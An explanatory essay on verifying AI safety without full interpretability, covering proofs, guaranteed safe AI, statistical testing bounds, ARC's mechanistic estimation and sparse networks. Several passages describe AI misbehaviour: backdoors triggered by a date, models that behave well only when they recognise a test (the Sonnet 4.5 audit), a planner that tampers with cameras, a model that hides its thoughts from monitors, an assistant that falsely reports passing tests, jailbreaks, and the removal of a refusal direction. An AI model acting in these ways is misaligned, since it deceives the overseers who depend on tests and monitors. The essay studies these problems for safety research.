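Suppose an inspector has to decide whether a language model will ever help someone attack a power grid. The inspector could try to prove that it won't on any input, read an explanation of how the model works and look for signs that it might, or run the model many times and watch what it does. If the network has no short explanation, the full one would take far too long to read. Proofs and tests have other limits, and a short explanation would only partly remove them.

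### Proofs that cover every input

No one can test a network on every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts. A proof has to save work by using the network's structure, as the compact proofs did. It must still account for every interaction between the network's parts, which is why ARC doubts that proofs will work for large networks.

ARC gives the example of an image-recognition network in which a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later curve detector. The weights between the two look as they should, so a researcher would normally conclude that the first neuron helps to activate the second. Proving this would also require showing that no neuron elsewhere cancels the signal. The same doubt applies to every other connection into the later neuron, and the researcher has to assume the worst case wherever the proof doesn't resolve it.

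Checking safety is even harder if someone has deliberately hidden bad behaviour in the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone could give a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect. A proof that a model never does harm would have to rule out such backdoors too.

These obstacles apply to large networks whether or not they are irreducible, and an irreducible network can still have properties that are easy to prove. Suppose a network steers a car, and engineers add a final step that reduces any steering angle above 30 degrees to 30. The proof that the steering angle never exceeds 30 degrees takes one line, even if the network's weights are random, because it doesn't depend on the weights.

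Certificates extend this idea to properties that do depend on the network. A ball rolling in a bowl keeps losing energy to friction, so we know it must come to rest without calculating its path. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that plays the role of the energy in this kind of argument. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), thinks a conventional proof of stability may be intractable for a network that controls a power grid, and proposes training a second network to act as a Lyapunov function. Finding the function may take a long search, but checking it takes much less computation, and the checker can be a small program that people trust.

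Irreducibility rules out a short account of everything a network does, but it doesn't rule out a short proof that the network never does one particular thing. Such a proof requires a precise definition of that thing. Engineers can define a stable power grid, but nobody has a comparable definition of an honest answer.

### Guarantees about effects

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which they say provides a guarantee even if the system remains uninterpretable. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof of safety, or a limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. For instance, an AI system might propose a schedule for a power grid, and the operators would carry it out only if the verifier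 showed that no line would overload. They wouldn't need to know how the system came up with the schedule.

This means people have to understand the world model, rather than the network, well enough to trust it. The world model may also have to be long, because the world may not have a short description. Lillicrap and Kording expected explanations of capable networks to be long for the same reason.

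Human behaviour is the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of it could be both understandable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing a range of things each person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. This keeps the world model simple but makes the guarantee harder to achieve. If the model allows every pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, a self-driving car may be able to meet the requirement only by hardly moving.

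They also answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that if it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan it approves for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For long plans, ε has to be very small. An error rate of one in a thousand guarantees only a 37% chance of safety over a thousand steps, and raising that to 99% takes an error rate of about one in 100,000. They add that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least has them written down. That is a good argument for having a world model, but it doesn't show that one can be accurate enough for systems that talk to millions of people.

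The specification is also a problem for such systems. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, which would require a very detailed model of the world. The alternative is a rule that it must never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying that would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs, so the approach would again depend on understanding the network.

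ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded a programme in this direction since 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026, Ammann, the programme's director, wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme had also moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. It now concentrates on verifying AI-written software and on systems such as energy grids. The programme changed in response to politics and the speed of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence that the original idea was technically wrong. But software and grids are also where specifications are easiest to write. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt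 Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn their own verifiable world models. People would not have to write these models but would still have to check them.

### Reading an account of the mechanism

For a human inspector, the absolute length of an explanation matters more than its length relative to the network. An explanation as long as Llama3-8B's weights would contain about 2.7 billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 90 years of full-time work to read it. An explanation a tenth as long would show that the model is not irreducible, but it would still take nine years to read.

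A thousand inspectors could divide up the full account and read it in about a month. But each would know only a thousandth of the model, and would miss any danger that arises when a part they read combines with a part someone else read. Dividing the work is safe only if the parts can be judged separately, which isn't possible in a tangled network.

Most inspectors have a narrower question, such as what the model does when someone asks about power grids, and they could read only the relevant pages. But a commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, points out that to be certain of the answer, the inspector must also know that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides the behavior those pages describe. Certainty about even a narrow question therefore requires some account of the whole model, though an inspector who can accept less than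 certainty can stop reading much sooner.

This also matters for law. Some American senators have suggested that opaque AI systems may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how a system operates. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the policy writer Dean Ball replies that rules demanding perfect explainability are "unlikely to age well". He relies on Wolfram's computational irreducibility, which doesn't rule out a short description. His conclusion is still reasonable, because a complete account of a model would be of little use to a regulator if it took decades to read. Ball expects engineers to make AI systems fairly, perhaps very, predictable without ever explaining them perfectly.

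### Testing on samples

Testing requires no explanation, so it works as well on an irreducible network as on any other. Its main limit comes from statistics. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that could plausibly have gone unnoticed, set this chance to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
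p ≈ 3/n        (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

After n tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes three thousand such tests, and ruling out a rate above one in a billion takes three billion. If people sent a model a billion prompts a day, a fault that rare would still turn up about once a day.

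Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably less than one per million miles. But a car with a failure rate of exactly one per million miles would pass this test 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, we can conclude only that the rate is below three per million miles.

Developers could run three billion tests. If each took a second of computing time, 10,000 machines would finish in three and a half days. But someone has to judge the results, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need over 900 years without a break. Developers would have to leave nearly all the judging to a program. If that program overlooked half of all failures at random, they would need twice as many tests, but if it always overlooked one kind of failure, no number of tests would reveal that kind. *Competing with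 sampling*, a post by ARC, adds that a model smarter than the program judging it could find ways to fool that program.

The bound also holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the network receives in use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to sharing the road with them. Attackers change the distribution on purpose by searching for inputs that cause failures, so the failure rate on ordinary prompts offers little protection against them. OpenAI and its partners evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

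A model could also behave differently because it recognises a test. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests with inputs from 2026 would find no failures, but the failure rate could jump from zero to nearly 100% overnight. ARC hopes mechanistic estimates will give the probability of such failures without anyone having to sample one of the rare inputs that cause them.

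Understanding part of a system can greatly reduce the amount of testing it needs. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car with two sensors that fail independently. If each misses an obstacle once in a thousand times, both miss it only once in a million. Testing each sensor a few thousand times is then enough, whereas testing the whole car would take about three million runs. But this works only if the failures are independent, and testing the sensors separately can't show that they are. Engineers have to know enough about how the sensors work to rule out a common cause of failure, such as fog.

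### If the network is a bag of heuristics

A bag of heuristics may be harder to inspect than its simple rules and frequent backups suggest, because overlapping rules may fail for the same reason. In the layer that Feucht and colleagues studied, neurons that look like separate rules belong to the same few waves, so one distorted wave could cause errors in many of them at once.

Checking each rule separately can also miss failures that arise when the votes are added. The voting scheme from the first section has 77 rules, which cover every sum up to 1,998. Suppose someone gives it 1,500 + 700, which equals 2,200. No range rule fires, because none covers numbers that high. The remainder rules fire correctly, and together they describe an even number that is divisible by 5 and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. But 10, 40, 70 and every thirtieth number after that also fit this description,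 so they all tie at three votes each. The scheme would give an essentially arbitrary answer, even though someone who checked all 77 rules one by one would find nothing wrong with any of them.

In this case, the inspector could have predicted the failure from the one-sentence description of the scheme, which shows where the windows stop. A network with thousands of irregular rules might have no such description, and the inspector could then find out what the votes add up to on an unfamiliar input only by trying it.

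The same reasoning suggests that a property such as honesty might not be located in any one rule. A coding assistant might have one rule that favours "all tests passed" when the program ran without errors, and another that favours reassuring replies when the user sounds impatient. Neither rule is dishonest, so an inspector looking for a dishonest rule wouldn't find one. But if a test fails without stopping the program, the two rules together could make the assistant tell an impatient user that all tests passed.

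This is an inference from arithmetic and games, and nobody has shown that safety-relevant behaviour in language models works this way. The transformers that Liu and colleagues trained on light switches failed on counts that were rare in training, and Leela's bias towards quiet moves overrode correct look-ahead. But some evidence suggests that safety-relevant behaviour can have a simpler mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, cites the claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If so, removing that direction should disable refusals, which is much simpler than changing thousands of rules.

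The two pictures may be compatible. Many rules could each contribute to the refusal direction, just as GPT-J's neurons jointly build a helix for a + b. An inspector could then read the total of these contributions on any input, which is very useful for monitoring, but would still need to know the rules to predict which unfamiliar inputs will produce a low total.

### Telling good actions from bad ones

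*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem that would remain even if researchers could explain networks. In its hypothetical example, a model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner uses the model to choose actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of these actions keep people safe, while others tamper with the cameras. If keeping people safe becomes harder, more of the actions that look good will involve tampering, so the planner needs a way to tell the two kinds apart.

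In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano uses prime numbers to show how this could go wrong. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a, multiplying n copies of it together and dividing by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. With a = 2:

```
n = 7      2^7 = 128, remainder 2       passes, and 7 is prime
n = 9      2^9 = 512, remainder 8       fails, as 9 = 3 × 3
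n = 561    2^561, remainder 2           passes, but 561 = 3 × 11 × 17
```

Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail for some choice of a. But 561 passes for every a, because of a coincidence: 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. Such exceptions, called Carmichael numbers, are rare. But someone who uses the test to search for a prime with some unusual extra property may still find a Carmichael number instead, if the property is rarer among primes than among other numbers. Similarly, a planner that searches for plans that lead to good footage may find one that involves tampering.

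The Fermat test for prime numbers can be described in a sentence, but knowing how it works doesn't tell you whether a particular number passed because it is prime or by coincidence. A short explanation of a network might likewise leave an inspector unable to tell good actions from bad ones.

Christiano argues that if no efficient method can detect when a model is tampering, alignment has a deeper problem than a lack of interpretability. Training couldn't teach the model to report tampering, even with perfect labels for every example, because there would be no efficient procedure for it to learn. In a sense, the model itself would lack the information about whether it was tampering. Interpretability wouldn't solve this problem, because it can only help find a method that already exists.

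A method does exist for primes. The number 67 multiplied by itself is 4,489, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, the only smaller numbers that could do this would be 1 and 560, so 67 shows that 561 is not prime. The Rabin–Miller test looks for numbers like this, and it has no exceptions like the Carmichael numbers. But people knew the Fermat test long before anyone found such an improvement in the 1970s, and Christiano sees no automatic way to get from the old test to the new one.

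He says he doesn't know of any clear case in which two distinct mechanisms can't be told apart efficiently. But he puts only about a 20% chance on a general theorem that they always can be, in a form strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. The figure is low because the theorem would be so sweeping, not because he thinks there is an 80% chance that real AI systems have this problem. If the theorem fails, there are other defences, such as building so many redundant sensors that tampering with them is harder than doing the job properly.

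### Whether partial understanding is enough

Since late 2025, interpretability researchers have disagreed openly about how much understanding to aim for. Google DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was disappointed with progress toward completely reverse-engineering networks and had given up on that goal. It would work instead on practical safety problems and judge its methods by whether they solve measurable tasks. One obstacle it lists is self-repair, in which backup components tend to hide the effect of an ablation. Another is that current models write at length and use outside tools, so a single answer may involve many runs of the network.

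The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this awareness. When they subtracted that direction from the activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. They found this without knowing much about how the model recognised tests, so the team concludes that "partial understanding sufficed".

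The 8% result showed that the 0% could not be trusted. However many tests Anthropic had run, the 3/n bound would have applied only to situations that the model recognised as tests. But the 8% isn't a reliable estimate of behaviour in use either. The true rate could be higher, because the change only partly suppressed the model's awareness. It could also be lower, because altering a model's activations may cause bad behaviour as a side effect. DeepMind's team describes ruling this out as a core difficulty.

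The example shows a difference between finding faults and ruling them out. A researcher who understands only one component may still discover that a model is dangerous or that a test is misleading. To show that the model is safe, the researcher also has to know that the components nobody understands won't cause harm. Partial understanding isn't enough for that without other evidence about those components.

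Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, largely accepts this. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he saw no realistic way to understand models well enough for robust guarantees. The interview's introduction suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help if other techniques fill the gaps. On those figures, a monitor would have an 81% chance of catching a dangerous thought on any one occasion. Over ten occasions, the chance of catching it at least once would rise only to about 90%, because the monitor would never detect the tenth of concepts it doesn't cover. These chances could be much lower if the model learned to hide its thoughts.

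Gao argues that researchers should keep aiming for full understanding. He compares current methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. If researchers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. He admits that full understanding may be impossible, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise for an explanation.

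In the comments on the two posts, one critic of the pragmatic approach wrote that "everyone sure seems to have given up" on the fundamental questions. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could reduce the risk substantially. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) says that both camps get something important right and miss something.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano observes that nobody can work out from the mechanism of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, how often it will solve simple maths problems. The only way to find out is to run it and count. If that is right, any safety assessment of such a model in 2026 has to rest on tests of behaviour, safeguards that limit what the model can do, and partial evidence from inside it, like that in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, rather than on a full explanation. Christiano estimates a 20% to 30% chance that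 existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

Researchers could measure how well a partial understanding of a model lets them detect faults. DeepMind's team describes an experiment in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who didn't know what it was, tried to discover it. This tests whether they can find a fault they know is there. A harder version would mix such models with ordinary ones, ask the researchers which are safe, and measure how often they cleared a model that had a hidden goal. The 3/n bound applies here too. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in a hundred, they would have to catch the hidden goal in all of about 300 models. Even then, the result would cover only goals that people had planted, which may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training.

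## Explanations for machines, and networks trained to be simpler

An explanation too long for anyone to read could still be useful to a computer program, and ARC has built its research programme on that possibility. Other researchers have tried to make explanations shorter by training networks to have simpler internal structures.

### An explanation nobody reads

ARC thinks that trained networks contain structures too complex for people to understand fully. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC proposes to describe these structures in a formal language. The description could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. A program would then use the description to estimate, for example, how often the network's outputs would be catastrophic.

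ARC gives a simple example of how knowing the structure helps. Suppose a second program, a catastrophe detector, checks a model's outputs, and analysis shows that it raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one output in a million, and the three are independent. The chance of an alarm is then 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6, or 10^-18. Developers would need to run the model about 10^18 times to see one alarm. They could instead estimate the probability of each condition separately with about a million runs each, or 3 million in total, though the estimate would be rough because a million runs contain only one case of each condition on average. If they didn't know the structure, 3 million tests without an alarm would show only that the rate is probably below one in a million.

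As with the car's two sensors, this works only if the conditions are independent, and the developers have to establish that from the structure of the model and the detector.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that would let a program estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

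In the full statement, a network M with weights θ takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. For a chess network, c could be a position and x the random choices in a game that starts from it. The program would then estimate how often the network wins from that position. With π for the explanation and G for the program that uses it (the estimator), the principle is:

```
For every network design M, there is an estimator G such that
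for all weights θ, there is an explanation π with

   length of π  ≤  constant × length of θ

and for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. time taken by G  ≤  constant × (1/ε²) × time to run M once

2. average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − mean of M over x)²
        ≤  ε² × average over c of (variance of M over x)

3. G is mechanistic
```

The first two numbered conditions require the estimator to be at least as accurate as random sampling in about the same time. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance. With ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs, and if the network wins half its games, the typical error in its estimated win rate is 0.005.

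The constant in the length limit can be greater than one, so the explanation can be longer than the network. An explanatorily irreducible network could therefore satisfy the principle. ARC wants some limit because it hopes to build the explanation during training, and a much larger explanation would slow training down. It also argues that it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to contain far more structure than its own size.

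Christiano's Game of Life example, in which a single pattern takes more bits to write down than the game's rules, seems to go against this. A commenter who had recently returned to ARC gave a possible answer in 2026, under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critical post by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi. The commenter writes that the explanation should cover only the network's structure, and that the estimator would work out the endless unimportant details itself as it gets more computing time. A network with a trillion weights would then need one explanation of roughly a trillion numbers for all typical questions. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice.

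### Why the context is needed

Without the context, an explanation could simply contain the answer. If the only question were how often a network wins at chess, the explanation could be a single number, say 0.62, and the estimator could print it. This would be short, fast and perfectly accurate, but it wouldn't explain anything about the network.

The context prevents this by turning one question into many. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10^30 possible contexts. An explanation made up of a trillion numbers can't list an answer for each, so the estimator has to calculate the answer from the explanation's description of the network. With only a thousand contexts, a table of answers would fit in the explanation and the cheat would work again.

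The principle requires accuracy only on average over contexts, because some contexts may be impossibly hard. For example, a context could be a computer program that the network has to run. The explanation has to be the same for every context, so it can't describe that program's structure. The principle therefore doesn't guarantee a good answer to a question chosen to defeat the estimator. An inspector with one particular danger in mind may need the extra advice for specific questions.

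### What "mechanistic" is supposed to exclude

The principle would be trivial without its last condition, because G could take random samples. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but loosely it means that the estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untried inputs resemble those it has tried.

Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, and the only available explanation suggests an average output of 0. The network is then run on 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs and outputs 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator must give 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because the runs show the outputs for only those 100 inputs and there is no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the rest.

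This looks perverse, and the mechanistic estimate is very inaccurate if the network always outputs 1. ARC thinks that the constant output must then have a short explanation, and that the estimator should change its answer only when it is given that explanation. This strictness makes more sense for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Someone relying on sampling would wrongly take good behaviour on a thousand tests as evidence that the model will behave well in real use.

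ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* extends the rule to every part of a network. If two neurons are active together on 100 samples, the estimator can't assume that they usually are. It can still choose at random which parts to examine, as long as it doesn't generalise from them. The post admits that readers will not come away with a complete sense of the concept. This is a weakness, because without a definition, researchers can't prove or refute the principle in general and can only test it on cases where they agree that a method counts.

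### Why structure should be enough

ARC believes the principle because it thinks a surprising average must have a cause. For example, a simple calculation might suggest that a circuit of logic gates with 100 inputs outputs 1 half the time, when the true share is 49%. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference, so a mechanistic estimator has to find it with the same effort.

The simple calculation can be wrong when different gates use the same input. For example, "x1 and x2" and "x2 and x3" are each true a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives a 1/16 chance that both are true. But both are true whenever x1, x2 and x3 are all true, which is 1/8 of the time. An explanation can identify the shared input, and the estimator can then correct its calculation without running the circuit.

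Or perhaps only ten of the 100 inputs matter, and by chance the output is 1 for 502 of their 1,024 settings. The explanation only has to identify the ten inputs. The estimator can then check all 1,024 settings and get the exact answer in about a tenth of the time sampling takes.

If the estimator has time to check only 512 of the settings, it assumes that half of the others give 1. This is only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is about matching sampling, not beating it. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure.

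### Finding the explanation

Because an explanation is useful only if someone can find it, ARC has another version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training program uses a random seed to produce the weights, and an explaining program uses the same seed to produce the explanation. The explaining program can take at most a constant times as long as the training program, and the explanation's estimates must match the accuracy of sampling on average over seeds.

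If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total cost doubles. ARC calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". That is fair if the cost only doubles, but the principle allows the explanation to take any constant multiple of the training time. If that multiple were 100, a developer who spent $100 million on training would have to spend another $10 billion on the explanation.

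The explaining program is meant to observe training and record each structure as it forms, because waiting until the end may be too late. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Someone could scramble a network in the same way, and no inspection of the finished weights would then help.

ARC also doesn't require that the estimator can check the explanation. Its example is a training program that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining program can detect that this happened but can't give a short proof of it, so the estimator has to accept the explanation without checking it. An outside inspector who had the weights and the explanations would therefore also need to know that the explaining program really ran alongside the training.

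In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. But he thinks it more likely than not that finding the explanation is much harder than finding the phenomenon itself. Good explanations could therefore always exist but be too hard to find to be useful in practice.

### Results on random problems

ARC has shown that mechanistic estimates can compete with sampling on several problems with no learned structure. One is to estimate what share of a ball lies inside all of many random half-spaces, where each half-space is the region on one side of a flat surface through the ball's centre. This is equivalent to estimating how often all the neurons in a one-layer random network are active together.

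In two dimensions, the overlap of two half-planes depends on the angle between the directions they face. If the angle is 60 degrees, they overlap in a third of the circle, whereas treating them as independent would give a quarter. With many half-spaces in many dimensions, an exact calculation is impractical. ARC's algorithm adds one half-space at a time and approximates the region after each step with a formula that contains only simple terms. It then computes the exact average of the final formula. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* uses similar methods for other random problems, such as counting the solutions to a random logic puzzle.

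The 2026 paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* applies this approach to networks with several layers. The networks have random, untrained weights, and their inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over these inputs.

For example, one can calculate a single neuron's average output without running it. Many neurons output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If that sum follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Ten thousand random samples would estimate this average with a typical error of 0.006.

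In a whole network, the sums only roughly follow a bell curve, and the neurons depend on one another. The algorithm therefore keeps track of statistics called cumulants for each layer. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants measure how much each neuron varies and how pairs of neurons vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly, and uses the weights to calculate those of each layer in turn. It ignores cumulants above a chosen order K, and its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the number of neurons per layer, n, grows.

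For networks of fixed depth, the researchers proved that the best version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error, provided the layers are wide enough. The proof covers neurons whose response is a polynomial, but the experiments used the more common kind described above. With 256 neurons per layer, the advantage depended heavily on depth:

| Hidden layers | Best versions of the algorithm, compared with sampling |
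|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. By the clock, the algorithm is often slower than sampling, because ARC made little effort to optimise the code.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers changed the last step of four-layer networks so that the output was 1 if a certain value exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. With the computing budget of 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing a probability of zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. On the same budget, the algorithm's error was under 30% for events about 100 times rarer than that, and it still beat every method they compared it with until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

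Developers could in principle use such estimates during training to penalise a disaster that has never occurred in any sample. As a first step, the researchers trained a small network to imitate a larger random one using only estimates. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Before it moved to random networks, ARC tried to estimate the probabilities of rare events in real but tiny language models. In the experiments Hilton describes, the models had one to four layers, and the input tokens were drawn independently at random. The "catastrophe" was that the model's top prediction was a particular token, such as "tree". The researchers chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

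Their best method that used the model's internals split the final internal state from each run into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turns 100,000 real states into 10 billion artificial ones, and a sorting trick avoids going through them one by one. The method is accurate only if the two parts are nearly independent.

Its main rival was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. For example, an input that is a thousand times more common in the new distribution than in the original counts a thousandth as much. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the method based on internal states, and both beat ordinary sampling.

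This is a modest result for the idea that understanding helps. The second-placed method uses only the last internal state, not how earlier layers produced it, and still begins with samples, so it hardly tests what a full explanation could do. Hilton expects importance sampling to fail where it matters most, because it has to find inputs that trigger the event. If a model behaves differently only from 2032, it might detect every fake newspaper a tester can produce, but a method that reads the internals might still find the branch that checks the date without triggering it.

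### The gap between random and trained networks

The algorithm for wide networks works because random weights leave the sums close to a bell curve, so the low-order cumulants contain nearly everything that matters. Training can make a few specific high-order cumulants important too. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the random case as part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the explanation after each step of training to show which extra statistics the estimator must track.

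ARC's furthest reported progress with trained weights is on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the weights after that layer are trained. The explanation can be large enough to include a set of tables that describe the function the network computes. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from these tables. Brute force works if the hidden layer is extremely wide, but ARC described the more realistic case as unsolved. As of October 2026, ARC does not appear to have published a full solution for any trained network of this kind, and it still has no estimate that matches sampling for the 432-weight network in AlgZoo.

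In 2026, ARC launched a public contest that also uses random networks, with prizes of at least $100,000. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, says the ultimate goal is to develop methods for trained networks, which it describes as "remarkably hard".

One of ARC's ideas for closing the gap is that if a network's weights have structure that affects its average behaviour, someone who knows the structure should be able to write the weights more briefly. The explanation could then be a compressed version of the network, and once no further compression is possible, the estimator could treat what remains as random. An irreducible network would then be an easy case, since it would have no structure to miss. ARC has since said that the idea doesn't quite work as stated. For example, a network might begin by scrambling its own weights, and the structure would then be in the scrambled version.

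The compressed version would also have to be quick to use. The recipe for AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned only by playing against itself, is very short because it includes no training data, but recovering the network from it requires repeating the entire training run. ARC suggests that the explanation might have to be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. In the same post, the author calls these thoughts half-baked and admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, adding that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

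Language models add another difficulty, because no formula describes the text that people will send them. ARC would let the estimator use samples to learn about the text, but not about the model. For example, the estimator could accept without a reason that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", which is a simple fact about text. According to the commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the fact that a model always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as the model itself, so it needs an explanation.

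Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

### Training networks with few connections

Developers could also try to train networks that are easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others.

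The researchers measured the size of circuits on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still reach a loss of 0.15 when everything else was fixed at its average. That loss corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They defined the size of the resulting circuit as the number of connections left between its components.

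The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. Another circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long text would dilute this average, and used that to make the model fail. They could predict this error from a short explanation, whereas the hand-made circuit for GPT-2 small was mostly no help in predicting errors.

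The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss on the training text. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. Making the models larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved the trade-off between ability and simplicity. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the eight billion weights in Llama3-8B.

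They also tried training a sparse model to help explain an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two. They describe the results as preliminary.

### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition leaves the network as it is and looks for a simpler way to write its weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split the weights into parts that must add up to the original weights. Each part should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few parts as possible. They chose these requirements to minimize the description length of the parts that the network uses on each input.

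A 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix contains a million numbers. The simplest kind of part detects one input pattern and writes one output pattern, so describing it takes 2,000 numbers. If the matrix splits into 2,000 such parts and each input needs ten of them, describing what the matrix does on one input takes 20,000 numbers, but describing all the parts takes 4 million, four times as many as the matrix itself contains. A network can therefore have a short explanation for each input without having a short explanation as a whole.

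Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks where they knew what the parts should be. One network squeezes five inputs through a layer with room for only two numbers, and the method recovered a separate part for each input. The method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, but they still worked with small networks. These results show that the method can find simple parts where they exist, but they leave open whether a language model is made of such parts.

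### Simpler, or only weaker

The sparse models had smaller circuits than ordinary models with the same loss, so the difference in size came from how the models were trained rather than from worse predictions of code. The clock network also suggests that training affects how simple a network becomes, because its switch from memorised answers to rotation depended on weight decay.

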